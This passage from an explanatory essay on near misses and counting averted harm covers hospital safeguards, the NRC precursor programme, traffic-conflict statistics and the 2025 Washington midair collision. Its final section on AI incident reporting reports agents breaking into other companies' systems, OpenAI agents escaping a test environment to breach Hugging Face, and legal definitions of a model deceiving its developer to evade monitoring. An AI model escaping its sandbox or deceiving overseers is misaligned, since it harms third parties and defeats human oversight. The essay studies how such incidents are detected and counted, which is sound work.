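If each department claims every error it could have stopped by itself, the claims add up to 2,200 patients saved from 1,000 errors, because many patients appear in two or three departments' claims. Without any safeguards, 1,000 patients would be harmed instead of 10, so the three together save 990. That is far more than 140, the sum of the effects of removing each safeguard alone. A hospital considering dropping the pharmacist's check needs the figure of 90, the number of additional patients who would be harmed if the other two safeguards stayed in place. To value the whole system, it needs the figure of 990.

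The numbers of errors caught do add up to 990, but they depend on the order of the checks. If the nurse checked before the pharmacist, the nurse would catch 800 errors and the pharmacist 180, with no change in the number of patients harmed. The Shapley value, a standard solution from game theory, averages each safeguard's contribution over every possible order. It credits the pharmacist with 435 patients, the nurse with 360 and the alarm with 195. That might be a fair way to divide the credit, but it doesn't show what would happen if the hospital dropped one of the checks.

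All these figures depend on the safeguards failing independently. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 errors come from a misprint in a dosing table that both the pharmacist and the nurse use, so both pass all 50. The alarm stops 25 of these, and the other 25 harm patients. The total number of patients harmed rises from 10 to about 35. People also adapt to each other. A nurse who knows that no pharmacist has seen the prescription may check it more carefully, in which case the pharmacist prevents less harm than calculated.

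### How the nuclear precursor programme works

In 1978 a review committee urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, to analyse potentially serious events at power plants. The accident at the Three Mile Island plant the following year made this more urgent. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) dates the resulting Accident Sequence Precursor programme to 1979. A precursor is an event that made damage to a reactor's core appreciably more likely. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts find precursors and assign a probability to each.

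The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first selects which events to analyse. Federal rules oblige nuclear plants to report certain failures, so the numbers depend less on people's willingness to report than those from voluntary schemes do. Staff at the Idaho National Laboratory read 100 to 200 of these reports a year, looking for events such as a loss of power from the grid, a failed safety system or an emergency shutdown with complications. They discard about 85% of the reports. NRC analysts review the rest and can often rule an event out with a rough worst-case calculation.

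For each remaining event, an analyst uses the NRC's computer model of the plant where it happened, which contains the combinations of failures that could damage the core and the probability of each failure. The analyst marks the equipment that failed in the event as failed and leaves the other equipment with its usual probability of failing. The analyst also considers whether the crew could have repaired something or found another way to cool the core.

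The last step is to run the model. If the reactor shut down unexpectedly or lost grid power, the result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that such an event would end in core damage. If a backup pump was broken for three months but was never needed, the result is the increase in the probability of core damage over those three months.

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if its estimated probability of becoming an accident is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor, which it reports to Congress, if the probability is at least 1 in 1,000. For events that begin with a shutdown or a loss of power, the precursor threshold can be higher than 1 in a million because the NRC compares them with a serious loss of cooling at the same plant. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists a loss of grid power at the South Texas plant,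 with a probability of 4 in a million, as a precursor. It excludes a transformer fire at the Waterford plant, even though the fire's probability was 6 in a million, because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million.

The most recent significant precursor in the NRC's 2024 list occurred in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel had cracked and leaked, and the lid had deteriorated. Debris could also have clogged the sump from which the plant would recirculate emergency cooling water, and the pumps might have failed while recirculating it. The NRC put the combined probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000. Assessing these faults together makes sense because the plant would have needed the sump and the pumps to keep the core cool if the lid had given way.

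The NRC's probabilities show how close an event came to an accident, not how much harm a safeguard averted. Suppose a plant loses grid power. Its diesel generators fail 1 time in 100, and if they do, a steam-driven pump fails to cool the core 1 time in 50. The conditional core damage probability is 1 in 5,000, because the model includes both safeguards. To estimate how much harm the generators averted, the analyst would have to remove them from the model, which raises the probability to 1 in 50. The generators therefore averted an expected 0.0198 core damage accidents, about 100 times the NRC's figure.

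### What the precursors add up to

Suppose a company records 11 precursors in a year, 10 with a 0.00001 probability of becoming an accident and one with a probability of 0.001. The probabilities sum to 0.0011, and the one serious event accounts for 91% of that. The next year the company records 20 precursors, each with a probability of 0.00001, for a sum of 0.0002. The count has risen by 82% while the total risk has fallen by 82%, so someone who saw only the counts would wrongly conclude that the second year was worse.

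The real figures are almost as lopsided. In 2024 American nuclear plants filed 165 reports, of which analysts selected 24 as potential precursors, and nine passed the threshold. A tenth precursor came from an inspection. Two of the ten were the same broken part in a diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant, which Hunter lists once for each of the plant's two reactors. Counting it twice is defensible because either core could have been damaged, but the total doesn't show that there was only one failure.

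Hunter reports 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of the two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72. If the two were equally serious and analysts had missed one, the count would have dropped by only one, but the estimated total risk would have dropped by about a third.

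Hunter found no significant increase in precursors or in total risk over the decade, and takes this as a sign that the companies' risk management and the NRC's oversight are effective. Both may well be effective, but the flat trend is weak evidence of that, because two very serious events in ten years are too few to show whether the rate of such events has doubled or halved. No event at a commercial nuclear plant in the 2025 fiscal year met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", the category in which the NRC reports significant precursors, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

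### Errors in the plant models

There have been too few real accidents to check these probabilities against. The NRC's list has seven significant precursors from June 1985 onwards, with probabilities that add up to 0.031, and none of them ended in core damage. We would expect that if the estimates were right, but if every estimate were ten times too low, the chance of no core damage would still be 73%.

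The models also omit some hazards. The NRC has included earthquakes in its analyses of broken equipment only since 2018, and high winds only since 2020. An identical broken pump could therefore get a higher probability in 2021 than it would have in 2016, although the plant was no more dangerous. Most of the models still don't cover fires and floods inside the plant. Fires are especially important because one fire can disable several safeguards at once. The NRC says that when a pump is broken, the most worrying fires are likely to be those that would also disable the equipment that could replace it. If a model doesn't cover fires, analysts consult the plant's own fire studies and judge whether the missing risk is large enough to matter.

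Faults that overlap in time are harder to add up. In the NRC's example, two pumps are each out of action for three months, and the outages overlap by six weeks. Suppose each month with one pump out adds 1 in a million to the probability of core damage, and each month with both out adds 20 in a million.

- If an analyst treats each pump separately and ignores the overlap, the total is 3 + 3 = 6 in a million.
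- The correct total is 1.5 for the weeks when only the first pump was missing, 1.5 for the weeks when only the second was, and 30 for the weeks when both were, or 33 in a million.
- If the analyst includes the overlap in the reports on both pumps, the two reports add up to 63 in a million.

NRC analysts look for overlaps by searching the plant's other reports, usually no more than a year back. They can still miss some, because plants don't normally have to report a pump failure if a redundant pump is working. The models already include the average chance that a pump is off for planned maintenance, so an analyst who marks a pump as off must first remove that average to avoid counting the maintenance twice.

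The NRC relies mainly on review to catch errors. A second analyst and a manager check every analysis of a potential precursor, and the company that runs the plant has 30 days to comment on each precursor. Where possible, analysts also vary the uncertain assumptions to see how much the result changes. The NRC is fairly modest about the programme, whose aims include only a "partial validation" of current risk assessment. Some errors have little effect on how events rank. If every probability were ten times too low, Davis-Besse would still be far more serious than the transformer fire at Waterford. Missing a hazard is worse, because it can make one type of fault wrongly look safer than another.

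### Near misses in seconds

Road safety researchers can film traffic and measure how narrowly cars miss each other, even though they have no model of every way a driver can fail. One common measure is post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. A gap of five seconds is uneventful, half a second is alarming, and at zero the vehicles collide.

Researchers used to estimate the number of crashes by applying a fixed ratio to the number of such conflicts, much as safety managers do with Heinrich's. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) lists avoiding this ratio as one advantage of extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the chance of floods larger than any on record. The method fits a curve to the smallest gaps and extends it to a gap of zero.

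In a common version of the method, the researcher chooses a threshold, say 1.5 seconds, and keeps only the gaps below it. The next step is to fit a curve to how far below the threshold these gaps fall. If d is the threshold in seconds, the chance that a conflict below the threshold is a collision is

R = (1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how widely the gaps spread below the threshold. The shape ξ describes how quickly very small gaps become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes R = e^(−d/σ). When ξ is far enough below zero, the curve ends before it reaches a collision, and R is zero. Both σ and ξ come from the observed gaps, so the method needs no crash records.

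The answer is extremely sensitive to the shape. The table below uses a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a scale of 0.2 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Conflicts with a gap under 1 second | Chance that a conflict is a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 1 in 270 |
| 0 | 8% | 1 in 1,800 |
| −0.1 | 6% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| −0.2 | 3% | 0 |

A researcher with 100 conflicts on film would struggle to tell 11 very short gaps from 8, or 8 from 6, yet the chance of a collision in the first row is almost 4,000 times that in the third. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* acknowledges that the method assumes the process is "sufficiently smooth" to extend beyond what anyone has observed. Even if that assumption is true, a small sample can leave the number of crashes almost completely uncertain.

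### Forecasts against recorded crashes

Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, tested the method at 12 junctions with traffic lights. They filmed each junction for eight hours, measured the gaps between crossing vehicles, and used the shortest gaps to estimate the number of right-angle collisions. Seven of the 12 estimates fell inside confidence intervals based on the crash records. That is encouraging for a method that used no crash data and so little filming, but if the estimates were accurate, nearly all of them would have fallen inside the intervals.

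They attribute the large uncertainty to observing for only eight hours. In a simulation, they needed three to six weeks of observation to match the precision of four years of crash counts. Observing for that long is a good solution to the problem of small samples and would still save years of waiting for crashes. Automatic tracking has since made it much easier.

More data doesn't help if the shortest gaps come from something harmless. *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, the full report by Songchitruksa and Tarko, describes queues that back up across a junction, where cars pass each other very slowly with tiny gaps. As with the corridor and the crane, the data set then mixes two kinds of near miss. Including the slow crossings probably exaggerates the risk, but leaving them all out would imply that a congested junction is safe. Songchitruksa and Tarko used the time each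 car spent crossing a spot as a stand-in for its speed and filtered out some of the slow crossings, but they acknowledge that there is no definite rule for setting the cutoff.

The choice of threshold causes similar trouble. The threshold has to exclude most ordinary gaps, or the curve will describe ordinary driving, but it also has to leave enough data to fit. Researchers usually choose it by looking at a graph or by keeping a fixed share of the most extreme cases, such as the worst 10% or 12%. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the threshold along with the model's other parameters. At three junctions in Surrey, British Columbia, this predicted crashes better than the usual methods. It removes an arbitrary choice but still requires extrapolating to zero.

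Tracking errors can also create false near misses. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of 56 sources, warns that a camera or laser scanner can score well on standard detection tests and still produce tracks too unstable for measuring conflicts. For instance, it may swap the identities of two cars when one passes behind the other. Extreme value methods are particularly vulnerable to such errors because they depend on the smallest gaps, and a single false gap of 0.1 seconds can change the shape of the fitted curve.

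Filming works only for junctions that already exist. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, wanted a method that planners could use before building one. They simulated five hours of traffic at each of five junctions in Leeds, England, using a driver model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They then fitted extreme value curves to the conflicts and compared the crash forecasts with police records for 2021 to 2023. When they fitted each hour separately and averaged the results, all five forecasts fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the real crash rate, but only three did when they combined the five hours into one fit.

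Scoring five out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the junctions had so few crashes that the intervals were very wide. At one junction, the police recorded a single crash in three years, and the interval ran from 0.01 to 1.86 crashes a year. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored five out of five. The formula that Liu and colleagues print also leaves out the number of conflicts, so a junction with ten times as many conflicts of the same severity would get the same forecast.

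Extrapolation can wrongly predict zero crashes. One of the combined fits did so for a junction where the police had recorded two crashes in three years, because the fitted curve ended about 0.2 seconds before a collision.

Liu and colleagues present their study mainly as a comparison of driver models, and the results are clearer for that purpose. At every junction, the traditional model, in which drivers follow simple rules, gave a forecast that was either invalid or zero. They suggest this was because, unlike earlier researchers, they had not adjusted the model to local traffic.

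Liu and colleagues also tried directly counting the crashes that the trained model produced. It produced none at three of the junctions, but at another they occurred at a rate of 47,304 a year, compared with fewer than three in reality. Liu and colleagues blame the training data, which contained many close calls but few or no crashes. The simulated drivers' crashes were unrealistic even though they got into close calls much as real drivers do.

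## Close calls before the 2025 midair collision in Washington

Road crashes are common enough for researchers to check their forecasts against police records, but midair collisions involving airliners are so rare that an airport can have thousands of close encounters without an accident, as Reagan National Airport in Washington did for years. An official who studied those encounters could have argued either that the safeguards were working or that they were close to failing.

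### The collision and the safeguards

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet arriving from Wichita collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, half a mile from the airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents. The board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, gave Congress its full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

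The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the east bank of the river with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. A helicopter at that altitude over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a jet approaching runway 33. The Black Hawk was at 278 feet, but its altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, an error within allowed tolerances, so the crew would have believed they were under the limit.

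The main safeguard was visual separation. Controllers there normally had to keep helicopters and airliners 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. If a pilot reported seeing the other aircraft and agreed to stay clear of it, the controller could drop those minimums and let the pilot judge the distance.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, and the instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had it in sight. Five airliners were approaching from the south, visible only as points of light, and he had probably picked out the wrong one. Because of poor radio reception, the crew also had not heard the word "circling", which would have warned them that the jet was going to turn towards runway 33.

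The next safeguard was a conflict alert on the controller's radar display. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller responded by asking the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again said that he had an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation.

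The jet's collision warning system announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision. The airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on that warning alone. A stronger warning would have instructed them to climb or descend, but the system suppresses it below 900 feet during descent to avoid false alarms. The pilots seem to have seen the helicopter about one second before impact.

One pilot's mistake weakened three safeguards, so they did not fail independently. The instructor had said he could see the jet, so the controller expected the helicopter to stay clear. If the jet's pilots were listening, they would have heard the controller approve visual separation and had the same reason to relax.

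### Counting the encounters

The most widely quoted figure is 15,214 "close proximity events" between helicopters and commercial aircraft from October 2021 to December 2024. In these events, according to FlightGlobal, the aircraft came within one nautical mile (6,076 feet) horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Flying's *NTSB Urges 'Immediate Action' at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* also reports that in 85 of them, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

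Homendy gives a second set of figures, from radar records for January 2018 to February 2025. Airplanes and helicopters on Route 4 and the adjoining Route 1 came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, including 348 times within 500 feet.

The two sets cover overlapping periods but use different criteria. A helicopter that passed 800 feet directly below a jet would appear only in the second set, while one that passed half a mile to the side at the same altitude would appear only in the first.

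Pilots reported very few of these encounters. A review of airline pilots' voluntary reports from February 2020 to October 2024 found 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport, or about 18 a year. (These are not the 85 very close events.) Automatic records show about 390 events a month by the widest definition. Many of those encounters gave nobody a reason to file a report, so dividing one number by the other doesn't give the reporting rate. Even so, the safety manager of the Army brigade that flew the helicopter knew of no reports of near midair collisions.

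### How little one accident shows

A severity ratio calculated by dividing the 15,214 events by the one collision would be weak because it would rest on a single accident, like the ratio for the slippery corridor. The count also stopped a month before the collision, but adding another 390 or so events for January would hardly change the result.

Statisticians usually model rare, independent accidents with the Poisson distribution. If L is the number of accidents to expect in a period of this length, then

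chance of at least one accident = 1 − e^(−L)

chance of at most one accident = (1 + L) × e^(−L)

The chance of at least one accident is 2.5% when L, the expected number of accidents, is about 0.025, and the chance of at most one is 2.5% when L is about 5.6. These values are the limits of the 95% confidence interval for L after a single accident. Dividing the number of encounters by each limit gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of encounters to accidents.

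| Encounters | Number | Encounters per accident, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 2,700 to 600,000 |
| Within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 15 to 3,400 |
| Within 1,000 feet, Routes 1 and 4 | 4,067 | 730 to 160,000 |
| Within 500 feet, Routes 1 and 4 | 348 | 62 to 14,000 |

The largest ratio in each row is about 220 times the smallest. In the first row, the interval runs from one collision every seven months to one every 130 years. If the FAA had halved the number of encounters over those 39 months, and the risk had fallen in proportion, it would have prevented between 0.013 and 2.8 collisions.

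A ratio from other research can't reliably show how many collisions to expect from the 348 encounters within 500 feet. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) uses an estimate that one in 40 near midair collisions between crewed aircraft ends in a collision. At that rate, the 348 encounters would have produced almost nine collisions. But in such studies, "near midair collision" usually means that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and many of the 348 were probably further apart than that.

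The interval also assumes that the investigator chose the airport before knowing about the accident. Suppose 100 airports each have 15,000 encounters, and one encounter in 750,000 ends in a collision. We would expect two collisions among the 1.5 million encounters. An investigator who visits an airport because it had one of those collisions will find one collision in 15,000 encounters and overestimate the risk by a factor of 50.

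This kind of selection removes the upper limit of 600,000, because an investigator who only visits airports that have had an accident will find at least one however small the risk is. The lower limit hardly changes. A fair estimate would need encounters and accidents from every airport with similar helicopter traffic, including those that had no accidents. But Washington's airspace is unusually complex, so pooling the airports would bring back the problem of the corridor and the crane.

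The long period without a collision before the accident was evidence that the route was not extremely dangerous, but it couldn't show that the route was safe enough. If one encounter in 1,000 ended in a collision, the chance of getting through 15,214 encounters without one would be less than one in a million. If the risk were one in 100,000, that chance would be 86%. But at 390 encounters a month, even this lower risk means a collision about every 21 years, which is far too often for an airport that handles airliners.

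### Warnings that the FAA had

The case for moving the helicopter route did not depend on any of these ratios. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet narrowly missed each other in the same area as the later collision. Controllers at the airport then formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the section of Route 4 beside the airport. The group made further proposals in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation from higher management for not adopting them. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, arguing in part that hotspots concern movement on the ground.

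The FAA also had automatic records from a system designed to flag risky operations, which Homendy says produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. The FAA had not used its radar data on close encounters to track the problem, and the jet's operator had no access to either data set.

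The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes in the probable cause the FAA's failure to regularly review its helicopter routes and available data and to act on recommendations. This is persuasive because the controllers identified the place and type of accident years in advance. But hindsight makes their warning look clearer than it was. To judge how much attention it deserved, we would need to know how many similar proposals from other airports the FAA had rejected with no accident afterward.

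### Routine shortcuts and false alarms

Sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" after the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. It means that people gradually come to accept a gap between the rules and what they usually do. Each time a shortcut causes no harm, it seems more reasonable, and the gap can widen.

Homendy applies this idea to visual separation. The rules required a helicopter pilot to identify an airliner before offering to stay clear of it. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered before he had seen the traffic, if he knew it was far away. In November 2024, auditors heard a controller tell the crews of arriving jets that helicopter pilots had them in sight before those pilots had said so. Controllers described a "make it work" attitude to heavy traffic. The board thinks the instructor on the accident flight had probably developed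 the same habit of answering early.

Of 523 helicopter flights analysed on the northern part of Route 4, 260 exceeded the altitude limit at some point. Altimeter errors may explain many of these, in which case the pilots thought they were complying. The effect on safety was still the same as that of a deliberate shortcut, and it also went unnoticed because the flights landed safely.

This drift makes it harder to estimate current risk from old encounters. Suppose pilots correctly identify the airliner 99% of the time in one year and 95% a few years later. Even if encounters are just as frequent and the aircraft pass at similar distances, five times as many encounters now depend on luck or another safeguard, and a fixed ratio of near misses to accidents would not reflect that change.

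Conflict alerts can lose their value in a similar way. In a 2007 study that Homendy cites, Allendoerfer and colleagues analysed 607 alerts at 22 air traffic facilities. An estimated 81–87% of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts, which give controllers no useful information. Controllers did not respond to 44% of the alerts at facilities handling traffic near airports, and no operational errors followed. When they did respond, they had usually acted before the alert sounded. Because of nuisance alerts alone, counting every alert as a prevented collision would overstate the number prevented at least fivefold. The overstatement would be larger if some of the remaining conflicts would not have ended in a collision.

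Controllers who hear so many nuisance alerts could learn to ignore the important ones. In the 30 minutes before the collision, an alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions, although some of these were the same alert continuing. He responded to the last alert about six seconds after it began, but the larger problem was what he said. Under the rules, he should have issued a safety alert to both crews with an instruction such as a turn or climb. Instead, he asked the helicopter crew a question. The alert looked and sounded the same whether two aircraft were drifting apart or about to collide, so it did little to help him judge how urgent the situation was.

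### Why near misses reassure people

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people treat a lucky escape as a success. They asked students and NASA staff to rate managers whose projects had ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the managers with near misses much like the successful ones, even though chance had helped to prevent a failure. Dillon and Tinsley argue that people feel safer after a near miss, whatever the calculated risk.

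Expertise does not seem to remove the effect. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes an experiment in which participants chose how much flood insurance to buy. Those who had experienced a near miss with flood damage bought less than those who had not, and in some cases bought none. This held for both the general public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters.

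Robin Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which reassure people, from "vulnerable" ones, which look like disasters that almost happened and make people more likely to take precautions. The same event can often be either, depending on how someone describes it. An airport could truthfully announce 15,214 encounters without a collision, or 85 occasions when a helicopter came within 1,500 feet of an airliner at nearly the same height. Dillon thinks these descriptions influence people mainly by changing how bad they imagine the consequences to be, and less by changing how likely they think a disaster is.

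Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, overstates the evidence when he says research shows unequivocally that near misses are much likelier to reassure people than to alarm them. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which a total of 841 students played a game of choosing where to live. In each of 400 rounds, a player picked a house in one of three villages, two of which were exposed to disasters. After a near miss, the player could see damaged houses nearby but kept the points from an undamaged one. Near misses made players slightly more likely to move, though much less so than losing points in a disaster did. The visible damage may have made these near misses the vulnerable kind, so the result fits Dillon's distinction better than it fits Sandman's summary.

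These experiments don't show what FAA managers were thinking. Many of the people responsible for the route had never seen the encounter data, and near misses they didn't know about could not have reassured them. The experiments are more relevant to the pilots and controllers, who routinely took part in such encounters and saw them end safely. But the controllers who tried to move the route saw the 2013 near miss as a warning.

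### Skill or luck

Thousands of encounters may have ended safely because pilots and controllers did their jobs. Two aircraft within a nautical mile and 400 feet of each other are closer than the normal minimums, so in most of the 15,214 events a pilot was probably using visual separation. If the pilot had seen the jet and was deliberately passing behind it, the encounter was not a near miss, because nothing unplanned happened. Homendy acknowledges in a note that pilots may have been successfully keeping apart in encounters that looked close on radar. On this reading, the count measures how often people used a safeguard that almost always worked.

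The distances give this reading some support. If the aircraft had passed each other at random within the larger zone, about 12% of the encounters, or nearly 1,900, would have come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, but only 85 did. Something kept the aircraft apart, but it may have been the layout of the routes. A helicopter following the river bank and a jet descending to the main runway can pass at a safe distance even if neither pilot has seen the other. The route to runway 33 crossed Route 4, and only 5–7% of northbound arrivals used that runway, so a good record on the usual approach is little evidence that the approach to runway 33 was safe.

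Official statistics on near midair collisions are meant to separate skill from luck. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* (2016) defines an event as "critical" if chance prevented the collision and "potential" if a pilot's action probably did. In a third category, a collision was improbable whatever the pilots did. Of 179 events nationwide in 2015, 28 were critical, 95 were potential, 32 were in the third category and 24 were unclassified. By these figures, pilots' actions prevented about three times as many collisions as chance did.

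Those figures probably understate how often luck prevented a collision, because they come from voluntary reports. Pilots can report a near miss they swerved to avoid but not one they never noticed. The Black Hawk's crew did not know they were about to collide with the jet. If they had passed 100 feet below it, they would have flown home without filing a report.

Radar tracks could provide better evidence. For each encounter, analysts could project both aircraft's paths from a minute earlier and calculate how close they would have come if neither had changed course. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters, 40 pairs were on course to pass within 200 feet, and in 36 of those a pilot turned or changed altitude in time. The other four pairs escaped through luck, perhaps because their projected paths were slightly wrong or a gust moved one aircraft. Helicopters also turn because the river bends, so analysts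 would need to compare these tracks with flights on the same route when no airliner was near. Cockpit recordings or interviews soon after each encounter could show whether the crew had identified the right aircraft.

Simulation could then estimate the harm that a particular safeguard averted. The board has already simulated the accident itself with a newer warning system, which could tell the jet's pilots to climb or descend at heights down to 300 feet. The system reduced the risk of a near midair collision by more than 90%. Running the recorded encounters through the same kind of model would give a conditional probability of harm for each encounter, with and without each safeguard. If data on far more than 85 very close encounters were available, extreme value methods might help extend the results to collisions.

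The NTSB has recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of them. This would let airports compare their counts and notice a dangerous crossing sooner. But if the database contains only distances and locations, its users won't be able to tell whether a helicopter pilot was watching the jet or the wrong lights.

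## Which AI failures are caught and counted

AI developers often have fuller records than the radar data from near Washington, which could not show what the helicopter pilots were looking at. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, leaves a transcript of the commands it ran and often of the reasoning it wrote beforehand. But a failure is counted only after someone finds it and decides that it qualifies. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic learned, in some cases months afterward, that their agents had broken into other companies' systems.

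### Where the counts come from

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of cases in which AI harmed someone or nearly did. Its incident numbers had reached 1,697 by late September 2026. Anyone can submit a case. The site has a leaderboard to encourage more submissions, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

Five cases on the front page that month illustrate the kind of incident the database includes. In two, police officers used licence-plate readers to track women they had relationships with. In the others, a man allegedly made sexual images of a former neighbour, an attacker in Zurich reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a stabbing, and an automated note-taker added false drug use to a patient's medical record. All five involve harm that had already happened, and four reached the database through news of an arrest, a guilty plea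 or a trial. Near misses are also eligible, but they seldom lead to court cases that newspapers would report.

The growth of the list is also hard to interpret. One of the police officers was arrested in 2022 and the Zurich attack took place in 2024, but both cases entered the database in September 2026. Sorting cases by the date of the event would solve that problem but would not account for changes in how much people use AI. If cases doubled in a year when people used AI three times as much, cases per use would have fallen by a third.

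The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that scans reputable news media for reports of harm, so it too depends on what journalists hear about. Developers find different problems through automated filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, slower monitors that examine suspicious exchanges, and staff searches of old logs. Each company then decides what to publish.

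Some of these publications are about customers who misuse a model. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) includes case studies of cyberattacks that relied on AI. A case study can show how an attacker worked, but not how many attackers the company missed. Totals of blocked requests or banned accounts also leave out missed attackers, and they can count one would-be attacker several times. Someone who rewords a forbidden request ten times produces ten blocks, and someone who opens a new account after each ban can produce several bans.

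Developers also can't see what people do with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore want reporting to cover everyone involved in deploying a model. If attackers moved from a monitored service to a downloaded model, the service would ban fewer accounts even though there were just as many attacks.

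| Source of the count | Who detects the event | Who decides whether it counts | What to divide the count by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public databases | Victims, police, journalists | Contributors and editors | All use of AI |
| Developers' disclosures | Developers' staff and monitors, outside testers, victims | The developer | Test runs or internal tasks searched |
| Misuse reports | Developers' filters and investigators | The developer | Accounts or requests on that developer's service |
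| Mandatory reports | Mostly the developer | The developer, applying a legal definition | Use of the models the law covers |

Automated detection misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The analysis excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors detected.

### What the definitions include

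Suppose an agent in a test tries to reach the open internet and a filter blocks it. The AI Incident Database might accept this as a near harm. The OECD's definition of an incident excludes it because it requires actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". The EU's AI Act also defines a "serious incident" by harm that has happened. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other cases.

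California's SB 53 makes developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Three parts of its definition require harm:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

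The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. No one has to be hurt, but the deception must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and it must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. This is the only part that can require a developer to report a near miss. The blocked agent would probably not qualify, because trying a forbidden connection isn't necessarily deception.

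New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of an incident. An earlier version limited incidents to those involving the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline. So for 2026, only California can have mandatory reports under this definition.

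In October 2026, the US government published a broader definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. It defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an AI agent takes without being instructed to and that compromises the operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

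The blocked agent fits that description of a near miss. But a near miss in the guidance is defined by how close an event came to a loss of control, and one in the database by how close it came to harm. An agent that escapes its test environment and does no damage outside it is a near miss in the ordinary sense, but it is already an incident under the federal guidance, where near misses are one step further back. Such a step can matter a lot. Heinrich's guess about unsafe acts cut the factory's estimate of injuries prevented by a factor of at least 500. Adding the two kinds of near miss together would therefore combine events at very different distances from harm.

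The federal definition also leaves out actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking, for example by hiding instructions on a web page. These actions may do as much damage, but they belong in a separate count of attacks.

### OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

The largest test of these definitions came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model behind the breach was a research prototype that the company did not plan to release.

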